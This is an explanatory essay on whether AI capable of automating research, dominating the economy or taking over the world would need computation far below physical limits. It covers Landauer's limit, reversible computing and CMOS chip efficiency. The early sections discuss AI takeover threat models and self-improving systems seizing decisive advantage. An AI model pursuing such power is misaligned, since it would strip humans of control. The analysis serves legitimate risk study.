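# Whether strategically decisive AI capability lies far below the physical limits of computing

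## What is being claimed, and what would follow from it?

Physics limits how much computation a machine can do with a given amount of energy and matter. Physicists and engineers have studied these limits since the middle of the twentieth century. Writers on artificial intelligence took them up later to find out how capable AI could become, how quickly, and whether these limits would stop it before it became dangerous.

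Many of those who worry about AI answer that no such law will help. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The physical limits on computation lie far above anything that people have built.
2. The AI capabilities that matter most need far less computation than those limits allow.
3. So the limits offer no reassurance. AI could become dangerous long before it came anywhere near them.

*How smart could a superintelligence get?* gives a short version of the claim. It is a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book by the AI-risk writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They write that human brains are not near the limits of physical possibility and that machines could get near those limits. They add that an AI strongly superior to humans on only "one or two dimensions" might already have a decisive advantage. Their example is the Spanish conquistadors, who overcame other societies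 with brains no different from their opponents'.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Even if the physical limits are high, the threshold for decisive capability could lie anywhere below them, and we can't work out from physics alone how much computation it takes to do research, run an economy or win a war. The threshold might lie below the computing power that companies already own, in which case the limits are irrelevant. It might lie above today's supply but within reach of a few decades of construction. Or it might lie above what anyone could build on Earth, which is the only case in which physical limits would protect anybody.

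The argument also omits the question of whether computation is what a capability mainly needs, which is separate from how much computation it needs. A developer could have all the chips it wanted and still lack data, laboratory results, factories or the right algorithm.

### Units, and the difference between training and running

The basic unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. FLOP measure the amount of computation done. FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures a machine's speed. One Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, does roughly 10^15 FLOP/s. FLOP/J, or operations per joule, measures energy efficiency. Since a watt is one joule per second, a chip that does 10^15 FLOP/s on 1,000 watts achieves 10^12 FLOP/J. These quantities range so widely that people compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors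 of ten. Six orders of magnitude is a factor of a million.

Developers train a model by adjusting its internal numbers over a very large body of data, and the total FLOP they use to do this is its training compute. They can then run as many copies of the trained model as they have machines for. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, the engineer Jacob Cannell (2023) puts the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4 at perhaps 10^25 FLOP. At full speed, a single H100 would need more than three hundred years to do that much computation, and ten thousand would need about twelve days.

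If a developer spreads the same work over a hundred days, its machines run at a little over 10^18 FLOP/s. If running one copy of a human-level system took 10^15 FLOP/s, a common guess for the human brain, those machines could run more than a thousand copies at once as soon as training ended. The thresholds for training and running such a system are therefore separate, and any developer with barely enough computing power to train one could run many copies.

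### Three thresholds

"Dangerous" is too vague to quantify. Three capabilities recur in the literature, and each has its own threshold, which is the least computation an AI would need to achieve it.

One strategically decisive capability is automating AI research, so that AI systems design better AI without human researchers. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) describes a related point, the crossover, beyond which most of the effort that improves a system comes from the system itself. Another is economic dominance, where AI lets its owner produce more than everyone else combined. The last is takeover, in which an AI system, or a group of people who control one, gains power that nobody else can resist. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists takeover by AI and takeover by humans as separate dangers, though they may need about the same amount of computing.

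Bostrom says a project has a decisive strategic advantage when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The project may consist of people, machines or both. A project with this advantage could take over but might not, and Bostrom treats the question of what it would want separately. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, applies the term to an AI that "could unilaterally crush or co-opt all competition, should it choose to".

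Both wordings define the advantage relative to rivals, which makes it harder to attach a fixed number of FLOP to it. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that could have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. If rivals have AI too, the computing needed for a takeover rises with theirs. The entry adds that domination may be much harder than destruction, so an AI could do enormous harm with less than a takeover would require.

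An actor with no rivals would need far less capability. Bostrom defines a "wise-singleton sustainability threshold" as the capabilities that a patient, careful and unopposed world power would need to eventually settle and rebuild much of the reachable universe. He argues that present-day humanity already exceeds this threshold, and that humans with stone axes perhaps did too. If he is right, a world power could exceed it without AI. But this result depends entirely on the absence of opposition, and an AI that tried to seize power in a world of eight billion people, their armies and other AI systems would have opponents from the start.

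There is good reason to expect the three thresholds to differ. Bostrom thinks a large enough collection of human-like digital minds could conceivably be overwhelmingly productive without having superhuman skill at strategy. An AI built for engineering might outdo the rest of the world at inventing technology but be useless at anything else.

Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book, tried to quantify the economic route. One estimate discussed there was that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold productivity gain to outcompete the rest of the world. That would make it equivalent to $10 trillion, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano called only a modest fraction of world output. He estimated that a thousandfold gain would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. Another participant, Diego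 Caleiro, objected that this overstates what a takeover requires, since a project could target only the armies, or could steal wealth faster than the world creates it. Christiano replied that AI looked better suited to production than to war, and that governments were more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than to let it steal theirs. More precise FLOP figures would not settle this disagreement, because it is about how force and property work.

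The thresholds are also linked. Bostrom argues that a system that excels at improving AI could use that skill to acquire whatever other abilities it lacks. A developer might then have to reach only the research threshold with its own computers, because the improved system would reach the others itself. How much further the system could improve would depend on how far it still was from the physical limits of computing.

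### Four things called "the limit"

People who write about "the limits of computing" may have any of four ceilings in mind.

| Ceiling | What sets it | What might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimate physics | Quantum mechanics and relativity, which bound how fast matter can change state and how much information it can hold | Nothing known |
| The Landauer limit | Thermodynamics: erasing one bit releases at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules of heat at room temperature | Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits |
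| CMOS chips | The size and energy needs of the transistors and wires in almost all present computers | A different kind of device |
| Earth's supply | Power stations, chip factories and the sunlight that reaches the planet | Time, money and eventually space |

Some of these ceilings are much further from today's machines than others. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a research note that its publishers describe as rough, estimates that the present kind of chip could become about 200 times more energy efficient, a figure taken from the research group Epoch. It puts the distance to the Landauer limit at roughly six orders of magnitude. The argument's first premise is therefore much safer when applied to thermodynamic limits than to the limits of the chips that factories can make. Chips and electricity matter most for what AI could do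 in the next ten years, because they will run short first.

Confusing the ceilings has caused misunderstandings. Yudkowsky estimated that the brain uses about 500,000 times more energy on its computing than thermodynamics requires. Cannell answered that this could mean two things. He denies the first, that engineers could match the brain on a millionth of its energy without giving up size, speed or reliability. He accepts the second, that the brain falls short of what a hypothetical reversible computer might achieve, but thinks it has no bearing on any machine that people could soon build.

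### What a low threshold leaves open

If all three thresholds lie far below every ceiling in the table, physical limits cannot keep AI from becoming decisive. They could still affect the danger by influencing how fast and how far AI improves after it passes a threshold, how large a lead one developer can build, and who can afford to take part.

Bostrom gives a simple model of the speed. He writes the rate at which a system's intelligence I improves as

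dI/dt = O / R

where O is optimization power, the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and R is recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving it. In one of his examples outside developers supply a constant effort c, recalcitrance falls as 1/I, and capability doubles every 18 months. At the crossover the system's own effort equals theirs, and from then on

dI/dt = (c + I) × I

The next doubling takes 7.5 months. Capability grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and, according to the equation, becomes infinite at 18 months. Bostrom notes that a real system would stop following this curve as it approached the physical limits, if not sooner.

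In Bostrom's model, a system whose growth has to stop at ten times the crossover level gets there after about 15.5 months. If growth can continue to a thousand times that level, the system needs barely two and a half months more. The height of the ceiling therefore has little effect on how long growth takes in this model, but it changes the final level a hundredfold. Bostrom offers the equation only as an illustration, and the shape of the recalcitrance curve is a guess. Improvement seems likely to get harder as a ceiling comes closer, in which case growth would slow well before reaching it.

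A developer's lead works in a similar way. In another of Bostrom's examples, one project starts six months ahead of its nearest rival, takes nine months to reach the crossover and then three more to reach strong superintelligence. It gets there three months before the rival reaches the crossover, and Bostrom thinks this would be enough for a decisive strategic advantage. The example depends on capability being able to rise far above the crossover. If the limit were just above it, the leader would stall and the rival would roughly catch up six months later. Six months is a realistic lead by historical standards. For six military and space technologies of the Cold War, from the fission bomb to missiles with several warheads, Bostrom finds that the leading country was between one month and five years ahead of the next.

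The ceiling on chip efficiency affects how many people could cross a given capability threshold, even where it doesn't affect whether anyone can. If a decisive system needed 100 megawatts of present-day chips, only large companies and governments could run one. If chips improved by the 200-fold that Forethought cites, the same computation would take half a megawatt, which many firms could afford.

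### Where the main writers stand

Yudkowsky long described a scenario in which a small team's system goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days or months, using very little computing power. Byrnes still expects something close to this from future brain-like AI. He guesses that one consumer gaming chip could run a human-level system and even train it from scratch. If so, tens of thousands of groups would have the hardware to build one.

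Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought ask how much further the AI that companies now train in data centres could improve once AI does the work of improving it. They see room for about twelve orders of magnitude of improvement from better software, six from better chips and five from more chips running on energy captured on Earth, provided that regulation and other human constraints do not limit progress. They measure software gains as "effective compute", in which a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency equals ten times more computing.

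Cannell holds that the brain is already close to the practical limits for conventional computers. In *Brain Efficiency* (2022), he argues that the gap between the brain and those limits determines how much hardware can still improve once machines match the brain. The limits matter a great deal to him because a small gap makes a sudden leap far beyond human ability unlikely.

Others doubt that computation is the main constraint. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that no mind, however powerful, could do some tasks well, such as predicting what a human brain will do. *Limits to Learning* argues that the fundamental limit on intelligence is data, which more chips alone would not supply.

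## How far away are the physical limits on computation?

The Landauer limit comes up more often in this debate than the other three ceilings. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, derived it in 1961. It applies to any machine that erases bits, whatever its material or design.

### Why erasing a bit releases heat

A bit is a physical object with two distinguishable states, such as a capacitor that is either charged or empty. To erase it, a machine sets it to 0 whatever its previous state. Under the basic laws of motion, different starting states of a closed system always lead to different end states, so a bit cannot be erased in isolation. The information about whether it was 0 or 1 must remain somewhere in its surroundings.

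If it survives in another bit of the computer, the machine has only moved the information. Otherwise, as Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), explains, it has gone into the microscopic motion of molecules, which nobody can track. The entropy of the surroundings then rises by at least k_B ln 2, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and the 2 stands for the two states the bit could have been in. Adding that much entropy to surroundings at temperature T means adding heat of at least

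E = k_B T ln 2

At 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, erasing one bit takes at least 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, so one joule is enough for at most about 3 × 10^20 erasures.

People often apply this charge to every step of a computation. The mathematician John von Neumann guessed as much in the 1950s, and Lloyd notes that he was wrong. The charge depends on how much information a step loses. DeBenedictis, Frank and colleagues, in *A Path Toward Ultra-Low-Energy Computing* (2016), write the general rule as

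E ≥ k_B T ln 2 × (H_before − H_after)

where H is the Shannon entropy of the data, the number of bits needed on average to describe it. An AND gate, for example, takes two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1. If all four input combinations are equally likely, H is 2 bits before the operation. Three of the four combinations give 0, so the output carries only 0.81 bits. The gate loses 1.19 bits and must release at least 0.82 k_B T of heat.

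Experiments support the principle. *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing* (2026) cites a laboratory verification from 2012 and a high-precision test from 2014.

### From erasures to arithmetic

Turning the Landauer limit into a limit on AI chips requires knowing how many bits a floating-point operation erases. Forethought reasons that an 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and puts out one, which loses 8 bits, and adds a couple more for intermediate steps. At 10 erasures per operation, the Landauer limit of 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule becomes 3 × 10^19 FLOP/J. Forethought assumed that the chips of early 2025 achieved about 10^13 FLOP/J, which is about 6.5 orders of magnitude below that limit.

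The figure for current chips is about right. *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (Frank and Edwards, 2023) lists an H100 at 3.96 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second on 700 watts, or 6 × 10^12 FLOP/J.

The figure of 10 erasures is much less certain. *Thermodynamic cost of inference and learning in physical neural networks* (2025) uses a similar count, assuming 16 erased bits for each 16-bit operation. The true loss could be a little smaller, because erasing a predictable bit loses less than one bit of information. *The Thermodynamic Costs of Simple Linear Regression* (2026) points out that the bits storing the exponent of each weight in a neural network are fairly predictable.

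These counts treat the operation as a single step and compare its inputs with its outputs. Real chips carry it out with many small gates, each of which loses information. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) examined a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers with very few transistors, about 300. Perhaps a tenth of these switch in any one operation, so their lower estimate was 30 switches. Their upper estimate, which allows for control circuits and other overheads, was 3,000. An 8-bit multiplier built in the same way would need about four times as many transistors.

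Building an operation out of logic gates can waste far more energy than performing it in a single device. DeBenedictis and colleagues analysed a memory cell that learns from a slowly changing environment and seldom has to change its state. As a single device, it could in principle lose as little as 0.0006 k_B T per operation. The same function built from standard logic gates loses at least 2.9 k_B T, almost 5,000 times more. Forethought's figure of 10 erasures therefore applies to an ideal device that does a whole multiplication at once, and nobody has a design for such a device that could replace the arithmetic units in an AI chip.

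A participant in an online discussion, *The next AI winter will be due to energy costs*, suggested a much more pessimistic count. They compared a games console with the Landauer limit and said that a million bit erasures per operation might explain much of the difference, though they thought a million seemed excessive. If that figure were right, the limit would be about 3 × 10^14 FLOP/J, only 35 times as efficient as 2025 chips.

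### Why a reliable bit costs more

Landauer's minimum also assumes a device that works perfectly while using almost no energy. In a real chip, heat makes electrons jitter, and an energy barrier has to keep a stored 0 from turning into a 1. The chance that heat flips a bit across a barrier of height E is roughly e^(−E/k_B T). With a barrier of k_B T ln 2, that chance is one half, so the bit would be useless.

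A barrier of 30 k_B T lowers the chance of error to about 10^-13, which is still too high for a large chip. An H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion cycles per second. If a tenth of them switch in each cycle, there are about 1.5 × 10^19 switches per second. With one chance of error per switch, the chip would make more than a million errors every second at 30 k_B T, and about one every three months at 60 k_B T. The higher barrier is almost 90 times the Landauer minimum, and ordinary chips turn that energy into heat each time they switch.

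This is why Ho and colleagues add one or two orders of magnitude for reliability. They assume that each switch uses between 3 × 10^-20 and 10^-18 joules and that each operation takes 30 to 3,000 switches. This gives a limit between 3 × 10^14 and 10^18 FLOP/J at 4-bit precision, with a midpoint of 2 × 10^16. Irreversible logic made of familiar gates could therefore become about three orders of magnitude more energy-efficient, with a range from one and a half to five. The wires between transistors use additional energy, and including them leads to the estimate Forethought cites, a 200-fold improvement for CMOS.

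*Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells* (2025) reports the same trade-off in measurements on silicon memory cells, where the experimenters could count single electrons. The fewer errors an erasure made, the less efficient it was. Even extremely slow erasure didn't reach the Landauer limit, because the cell could not start out in thermal equilibrium.

Landauer's limit falls with temperature, but cooling a computer doesn't reduce the minimum total energy it needs, because the energy used for refrigeration cancels the saving. The limit is 75 times lower at 4 kelvin than at 300 kelvin, but even a perfect refrigerator needs 74 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 4 kelvin to room temperature. Real refrigerators need more. Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, reports on a superconducting memory bit that uses an estimated five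 times the limit to flip at −269 °C, and adds that cooling offsets much of its claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips. Cold devices can still use less energy overall if they are closer to their own limit than warm ones are to theirs.

### Computing without erasing

Landauer's formula sets no minimum energy for an operation that loses no information. NOT is one such operation, since its output reveals its input. AND loses information, but a larger gate can compute it without loss. The Toffoli gate takes three bits, passes the first two through unchanged, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two. Toffoli gates alone can perform any computation.

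A machine that never deletes anything has to store every intermediate result, so its memory soon fills up. Landauer considered this a dead end, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025), but his IBM colleague Charles Bennett found a solution in 1973. The machine runs the computation forward, copies the answer into blank memory, and then runs the computation backward, which returns the working memory to its original blank state without erasing anything. According to *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* (2026), Bennett showed how to convert any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, into a reversible one that computes the same function.

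A reversible computer would eventually have to erase its answers, but its minimum energy use would depend only on the number of bits in the answer, not on the steps in between. A language model with 10^11 active parameters does about 2 × 10^11 operations for each token, or piece of a word, that it produces. At 16 erasures per operation, the Landauer minimum is about 9 × 10^-9 joules per token. An article from Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, gives a minimum of 3.4 × 10^-20 joules, because it counts only the 12 bits that a token contains. It concludes that today's chips use about 5 × 10^19 times more energy than they must. Both minimums follow from the same formula, but only a perfect reversible computer could approach the lower one.

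Reversible computing takes more time and requires different circuits. Running everything backward doubles the time, although Bennett showed in 1989 that a machine can save much of that time by using somewhat more memory. In ordinary CMOS, the power supply switches abruptly, and the charge loses energy as heat when it falls through the full voltage. Adiabatic circuits raise and lower the voltage gradually, so the charge never falls far and most of the energy returns to the supply. Slower changes produce less heat, until leakage through the transistors becomes the main source of loss.

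Below that point, heat per operation falls roughly in proportion to speed. A company that bought a hundred times as many chips and ran them at a hundredth of the speed would get the same amount of computing for about a hundredth of the energy. This arrangement suits AI because its calculations split easily across many chips, but it makes sense only if chips are cheap compared with electricity.

Adiabatic gates must also avoid erasing bits to save much energy. According to *RENESIS* (2026), which presents software for converting ordinary circuit designs into reversible ones, an adiabatic gate that erases a bit loses energy on the scale of an ordinary switch, far more than k_B T ln 2.

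Frank and Edwards calculate that adiabatic CMOS could be up to about 400 times more efficient than conventional CMOS, before counting the overheads of reversible design. FirstPrinciples mentions theoretical estimates of up to 4,000 times. Working hardware is far less efficient than either estimate. In August 2025 the London company Vaire Computing, where Michael Frank now works, tested a chip called Ice River. According to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*, it used about 30 per cent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. Vaire had earlier said that component tests pointed to a saving of about half, according to Kahn (2025) in *Fortune*. Its cofounder Hannah Earley told eeNews Europe that the first chip had only simple logic, shift registers and adders, because the engineers had concentrated on the part that recycles energy. The company hopes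 to have a commercially competitive chip in 2027 or 2028.

Other devices might go further. Johnson (2026), in slides from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, lists an adiabatic superconducting circuit that uses about 10^-21 joules per bit operation at 4 kelvin. Including the energy for perfect refrigeration, the total would be about 7 × 10^-20 joules, 26 times the room-temperature Landauer limit. Loss (2026), in *Classical Reversible Computation by Quantum Coherence*, proposes reversible logic that is based on the spins of single electrons and could use five to seven orders of magnitude less energy than a Toffoli gate in CMOS. Reversible computing shows that the Landauer limit is not absolute, but the prototypes give little reason to expect AI chips to pass it soon.

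### The ultimate speed limit

Even a computer that wasted no energy could not be infinitely fast. A physical system needs time to change from one state into another that is fully distinguishable from it, and the less energy it has, the longer this takes. The Margolus–Levitin theorem gives the shortest possible time as

Δt = πħ / 2E

where E is the system's average energy above its lowest state and ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. The most operations it can do per second is therefore 2E/πħ. The machine has to contain this energy but need not use it up. Nor does it help to add processors, as Lloyd explains in *Computational capacity of the universe*: if N gates share the energy, each runs N times more slowly.

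Lloyd applied the formula to one kilogram of matter, which contains 9 × 10^16 joules by E = mc². That much energy allows 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second, more than 10^35 times the speed of an H100, although one FLOP consists of many elementary operations.

Nobody proposes to build anything close to this. Almost all the energy in ordinary matter is in the mass of its particles, and a computer would have to turn that mass into radiation to use it. Lloyd calculates that the computer's memory would be a plasma at almost a billion degrees, and compares it to a thermonuclear explosion. The computer would also have to get rid of its errors as heat. Even with fewer than one error in 10^10 operations, it would need a power supply of 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun's output.

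Gravity may lower the bound. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* derives a limit that is three orders of magnitude tighter for parallel computation and nine for serial computation. A kilogram of matter that stayed solid would be slower still. Lloyd estimates that it could do about 10^40 operations per second if each of its roughly 10^25 atomic nuclei stored one bit and each bit changed 10^15 times a second. He warns that reading data in and out of such a machine would be a serious problem, and nobody knows how to build one.

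### How much energy there is to use

Total computing depends on energy supply as well as efficiency. Forethought estimated in 2025 that AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity. It supposes that this share could grow a hundredfold, to between 10 and 30 per cent, and that solar power on Earth could increase the whole economy's energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together these changes would multiply the energy available for AI by 300,000, which Forethought gives as about five orders of magnitude. Capturing all the Sun's output in space would multiply it by a further billion, or nine orders of magnitude.

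Even the terrestrial estimate is extreme. Humanity uses about 2 × 10^13 watts, and 3,000 times that is roughly a third of all the sunlight that strikes the planet. The further hundredfold gain from growth in AI's share of electricity is far easier to imagine because it needs no new source of energy. It would come at the expense of other users.

Gains in chip efficiency multiply with gains in energy supply. Chips at the Landauer limit, powered by sunlight on Earth, would allow 11 or 12 orders of magnitude more computation than in 2025. Even if chips improved only 200-fold, the increase would still be more than seven orders of magnitude. The claim that physics leaves a great deal of room therefore holds despite doubts about how many bits an operation erases, but on the pessimistic figures most of the increase would come from building power plants and chip factories on a scale that nobody has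 attempted.

The effect on capability is harder to estimate. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, equate a thousandfold increase in effective compute with one jump like that from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If that relationship held, a millionfold gain from better chip technology would produce about two such jumps, and more chips and energy would produce two to five more. They call their estimates of the room for growth very rough.

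The table collects the bounds. Efficiency, speed and energy supply have different units, so only rows of the same kind are comparable.

| Bound | Estimate | Room above the starting point | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Efficiency, compared with 10^13 FLOP/J** | | | |
| CMOS chips, including wires | About 200 times the chips of 2023 | About 2 orders of magnitude | Ho and colleagues |
| Reliable irreversible switching, without wires | 3 × 10^14 to 10^18 FLOP/J at 4-bit precision | 1.5 to 5 orders | Ho and colleagues |
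| Landauer limit, 10 erasures per operation | 3 × 10^19 FLOP/J at 8-bit precision | 6.5 orders | Forethought |
| Reversible computing | No known minimum per operation | Up to 400-fold over conventional CMOS in models | Frank and Edwards |
| **Speed of one kilogram, compared with 10^15 FLOP/s** | | | |
| Ordinary matter, one bit per nucleus | 10^40 operations per second | About 25 orders | Lloyd |
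| Margolus–Levitin, all mass used as energy | 2E/πħ = 5 × 10^50 operations per second | More than 35 orders | Lloyd |
| **Energy supply, compared with AI's use in 2025** | | | |
| Sunlight on Earth | 300,000 times as much | About 5 orders | Forethought |
| The Sun's whole output | A billion times more again | About 9 further orders | Forethought |

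## How much better can ordinary chips get?

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in a 2023 paper that CMOS chips could become about 200 times more energy-efficient. The estimate's reliability depends on their method, and the improvement still available today depends on how much of that gain chip makers have already achieved.

### Where a chip's energy goes

A transistor is an electrical switch. It turns on when charge builds up on a part called the gate and off when the charge drains away, and each change uses energy. The wires between transistors hold charge too, so sending a signal along a wire means charging or discharging it, which also uses energy. Transistors also leak a small current even when they are off, which wastes energy as heat.

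Ho and colleagues collected typical figures for modern chips. A femtojoule (fJ) is 10^-15 joules.

| Step | Energy |
|---|---|
| One 16-bit floating-point operation | About 150 fJ |
| Moving one bit across the chip | 600 fJ |
| Moving one bit off the chip | 1,000 to 10,000 fJ |
| Fetching one bit from main memory (DRAM) | About 5,000 fJ |

Fetching a 16-bit number from memory therefore takes about 80,000 fJ, more than 500 times the energy of the operation that uses it. Designers cope by fetching each number once and using it in hundreds of operations. Even so, an H100 at full speed uses about 700 fJ per 16-bit operation, and only a fifth of that goes to the arithmetic.

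Miniaturisation caused this imbalance. The energy a transistor needs falls with the square of its length, so each generation of smaller transistors used much less. But a wire's capacitance per millimetre (the charge it holds per volt) hardly changes as the wire gets thinner, and a modern chip contains kilometres of wire. Ho and colleagues cite a 2004 study that attributed about half of switching energy to wires, and they think the share has grown since.

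### How the 200-fold estimate works

The estimate adds the energy of the transistors to the energy of the wires:

E = Q_S × N_T + C_L × L × N × V²

Q_S is the energy per transistor switch, and N_T is the number of switches per operation. In the second term, C_L is the capacitance per metre of wire, L is the average wire length, N is the number of wires charged per operation, and V is the supply voltage. The aim is to find the lowest value each could reach in a chip that does arithmetic on 4-bit numbers and is optimised only for energy.

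The ranges given earlier for transistors (3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules per switch and 30 to 3,000 switches per operation) have a geometric midpoint of 1.9 × 10^16 FLOP/J. The upper figure of 3,000 switches allows for ten times as many transistors as a bare multiplier has, which seems realistic given the H100's design. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it completes per clock cycle. If a third of them serve 16-bit arithmetic, that is still about ten times the 4,800 that a simple 16-bit multiplier would need.

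The wires are harder to improve. Their capacitance has stayed at about 2 × 10^-10 farads per metre since at least 2007. Better insulation between wires could lower it by a factor of four at most, and the best insulators tend to be too brittle to survive manufacturing. Spacing the wires further apart would also help, but it makes the chip larger, so signals have further to travel, and even light travels only 16 centimetres during one H100 clock cycle. Ho and colleagues still allow for a tenfold reduction. In their estimate, the average wire shrinks from about 240 nanometres today to between 190 and 12.5 nanometres, depending on how small transistors can get.

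Lowering the voltage offers the largest gain because the formula squares it. Chips now run at about 0.7 volts, and going down to 0.1 would cut the energy used by the wires 49-fold. In theory a transistor can still switch at 0.036 volts, but at that voltage its on current is only about four times its off current, and correcting the resulting errors would probably cancel the saving. Lower voltage also slows circuits, so they leak for longer during each operation. In one study, a multiplier circuit used the least energy at about 0.2 volts. The estimate uses a range of 0.1 to 0.6 volts.

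Multiplying these inputs gives a limit for the wires between about 2 × 10^13 and 10^19 FLOP/J. (The paper's summary table lists the upper end as 1.3 × 10^18, but its inputs give 1.3 × 10^19, which agrees with a figure elsewhere in the text.) The middle of this range is close to the midpoint for transistors, so neither term can be ignored.

Leakage doesn't matter much. Eighty billion transistors of an older type would leak 520 watts, most of an H100's power budget. The same number of FinFETs, whose gate wraps around a raised fin of silicon and shuts off the current more completely, would leak about 0.01 watts. Future transistors could leak even less, which would keep leakage well below the power lost in switching and wires in all but the most optimistic cases.

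Ho and colleagues then repeatedly drew random values from all the ranges and calculated the total for each draw. The geometric mean was 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule. To compare this with the H100's 16-bit figure of 1.4 × 10^12, they assumed that energy rises with the square of the number of bits, because simple multiplication pairs every bit of one number with every bit of the other. A 16-bit operation then needs 16 times the energy of a four-bit one, so the 16-bit limit is 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP/J, 207 times the H100's efficiency. They put the chance that progress stops before a 200-fold gain at 50 per cent, and their summary gives a range of 50-fold to 1,000-fold.

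### How much of it chip makers have used

Manufacturers' specifications show how much chips have improved since the H100. NVIDIA gives 8-bit and 4-bit speeds for Blackwell Ultra, its main AI chip of 2025, and Lockwood, who keeps technical notes on AI hardware, lists the 16-bit speed. NVIDIA's June 2026 datasheet covers Rubin, the successor to Blackwell Ultra. Microsoft's *Maia 200* announces a 750-watt chip for running trained models. Microsoft also published a comparison, reprinted in heise online's *Microsoft Azure*, that adds 16-bit speeds for Maia and figures for Google's TPU v7, though Microsoft had to estimate the TPU's power.

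The efficiencies below are peak speed divided by design power, in trillions of operations per joule. The limit at 8 bits follows from the same square rule.

| Chip | Design power | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | 700 W | 1.4 | 2.9 | No 4-bit mode |
| TPU v7 (2025) | About 1,000 W | 2.3 | 4.6 | No 4-bit mode |
| Blackwell Ultra (2025) | 1,400 W | 1.8 | 3.6 | 11 |
| Maia 200 (2026) | 750 W | 1.7 | 6.8 | 14 |
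| Rubin (2026) | 1,800 W | 2.2 | 9.7 | 19 |
| Estimated CMOS limit | | 290 | 1,200 | 4,700 |

All these speeds are for dense arithmetic, in which the chip does every multiplication. Manufacturers also advertise higher speeds for sparse arithmetic, in which the chip skips some of the multiplications. Frank and Edwards list the sparse speed for the H100, which is twice the figure here.

At 16 bits, Rubin is only 1.6 times as efficient as the H100, leaving room for about a 130-fold improvement, down from 207-fold. Rubin's efficiency is 120 times below the limit at 8 bits and 240 times below it at 4 bits. Rubin at 4 bits is 14 times as efficient as the H100 at 16 bits, but most of that gain comes from using numbers with fewer bits. The estimate had already counted that gain, so it would be wrong to conclude that only a 15-fold improvement remains.

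Energy efficiency at a fixed precision has improved unevenly. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that efficiency had historically doubled every two years, which would give a fourfold gain over four years. From the H100 to Rubin, efficiency rose 3.4-fold at 8 bits, close to the trend, but only 1.6-fold at 16 bits, or 12 per cent a year. Meta's MTIA chip had already reached 2.1 trillion 16-bit operations per joule by 2024, almost as many as Rubin. Designers have concentrated on the low-precision numbers that AI models can tolerate. According to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), NVIDIA described this at the industry conference as a progression from 8-bit numbers in 2023 to 4-bit numbers and then to skipping values near zero.

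The power figures in this comparison are uncertain. Rubin's 1,800 watts is an assumption in NVIDIA's performance projections, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* gives a final rating of 2,300 watts. If the datasheet's speeds apply at that rating, Rubin's efficiency at 16 bits is 170 times below the limit and about the same as that of Blackwell Ultra and Maia. NVIDIA also cautions that design power is a planning figure and doesn't predict what a chip will draw on a given task. These uncertainties are small beside the estimate's 50-fold to 1,000-fold range, and either way chip makers have used little of the headroom.

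### Does the estimate hold up?

Four-bit arithmetic is now a standard feature of AI chips. It looked like an optimistic assumption in 2023, when researchers had only begun to propose training neural networks that way. NVIDIA's version stores an extra 8-bit scaling factor for every 16 numbers, so each number takes 4.5 bits in total. The company says the loss of accuracy compared with 8 bits is often under 1 per cent. Some parts of a model still need more than 4 bits. ServeTheHome reported that not all functions of Google's TPU 8t, a training chip, suit 4-bit numbers.

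The square rule is more doubtful. It fits multiplication well, but the energy needed to move a number rises only in proportion to its bits. If energy rose in proportion to bits throughout, the 16-bit limit would be four times higher and the H100 would have started about 840-fold below it. Recent chips fall between the two rules. AMD lists its MI455X, launched in July 2026, at 5 × 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers, 20 × 10^15 with 8-bit and 40 × 10^15 with 4-bit. Speed quadruples from 16 to 8 bits but only doubles from 8 to 4. These ratios also reflect how much of the chip AMD gave to each format, so they are weak evidence about physics.

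Memory is a bigger problem for the estimate. Ho and colleagues based their wire lengths mainly on wires inside the arithmetic unit, and said that real chips also use energy to move data over the longer connections to memory. At the CMOS limit, a 4-bit operation would take about 0.2 fJ. Fetching one 4-bit number from memory at today's 5,000 fJ per bit would take as much energy as 94,000 such operations.

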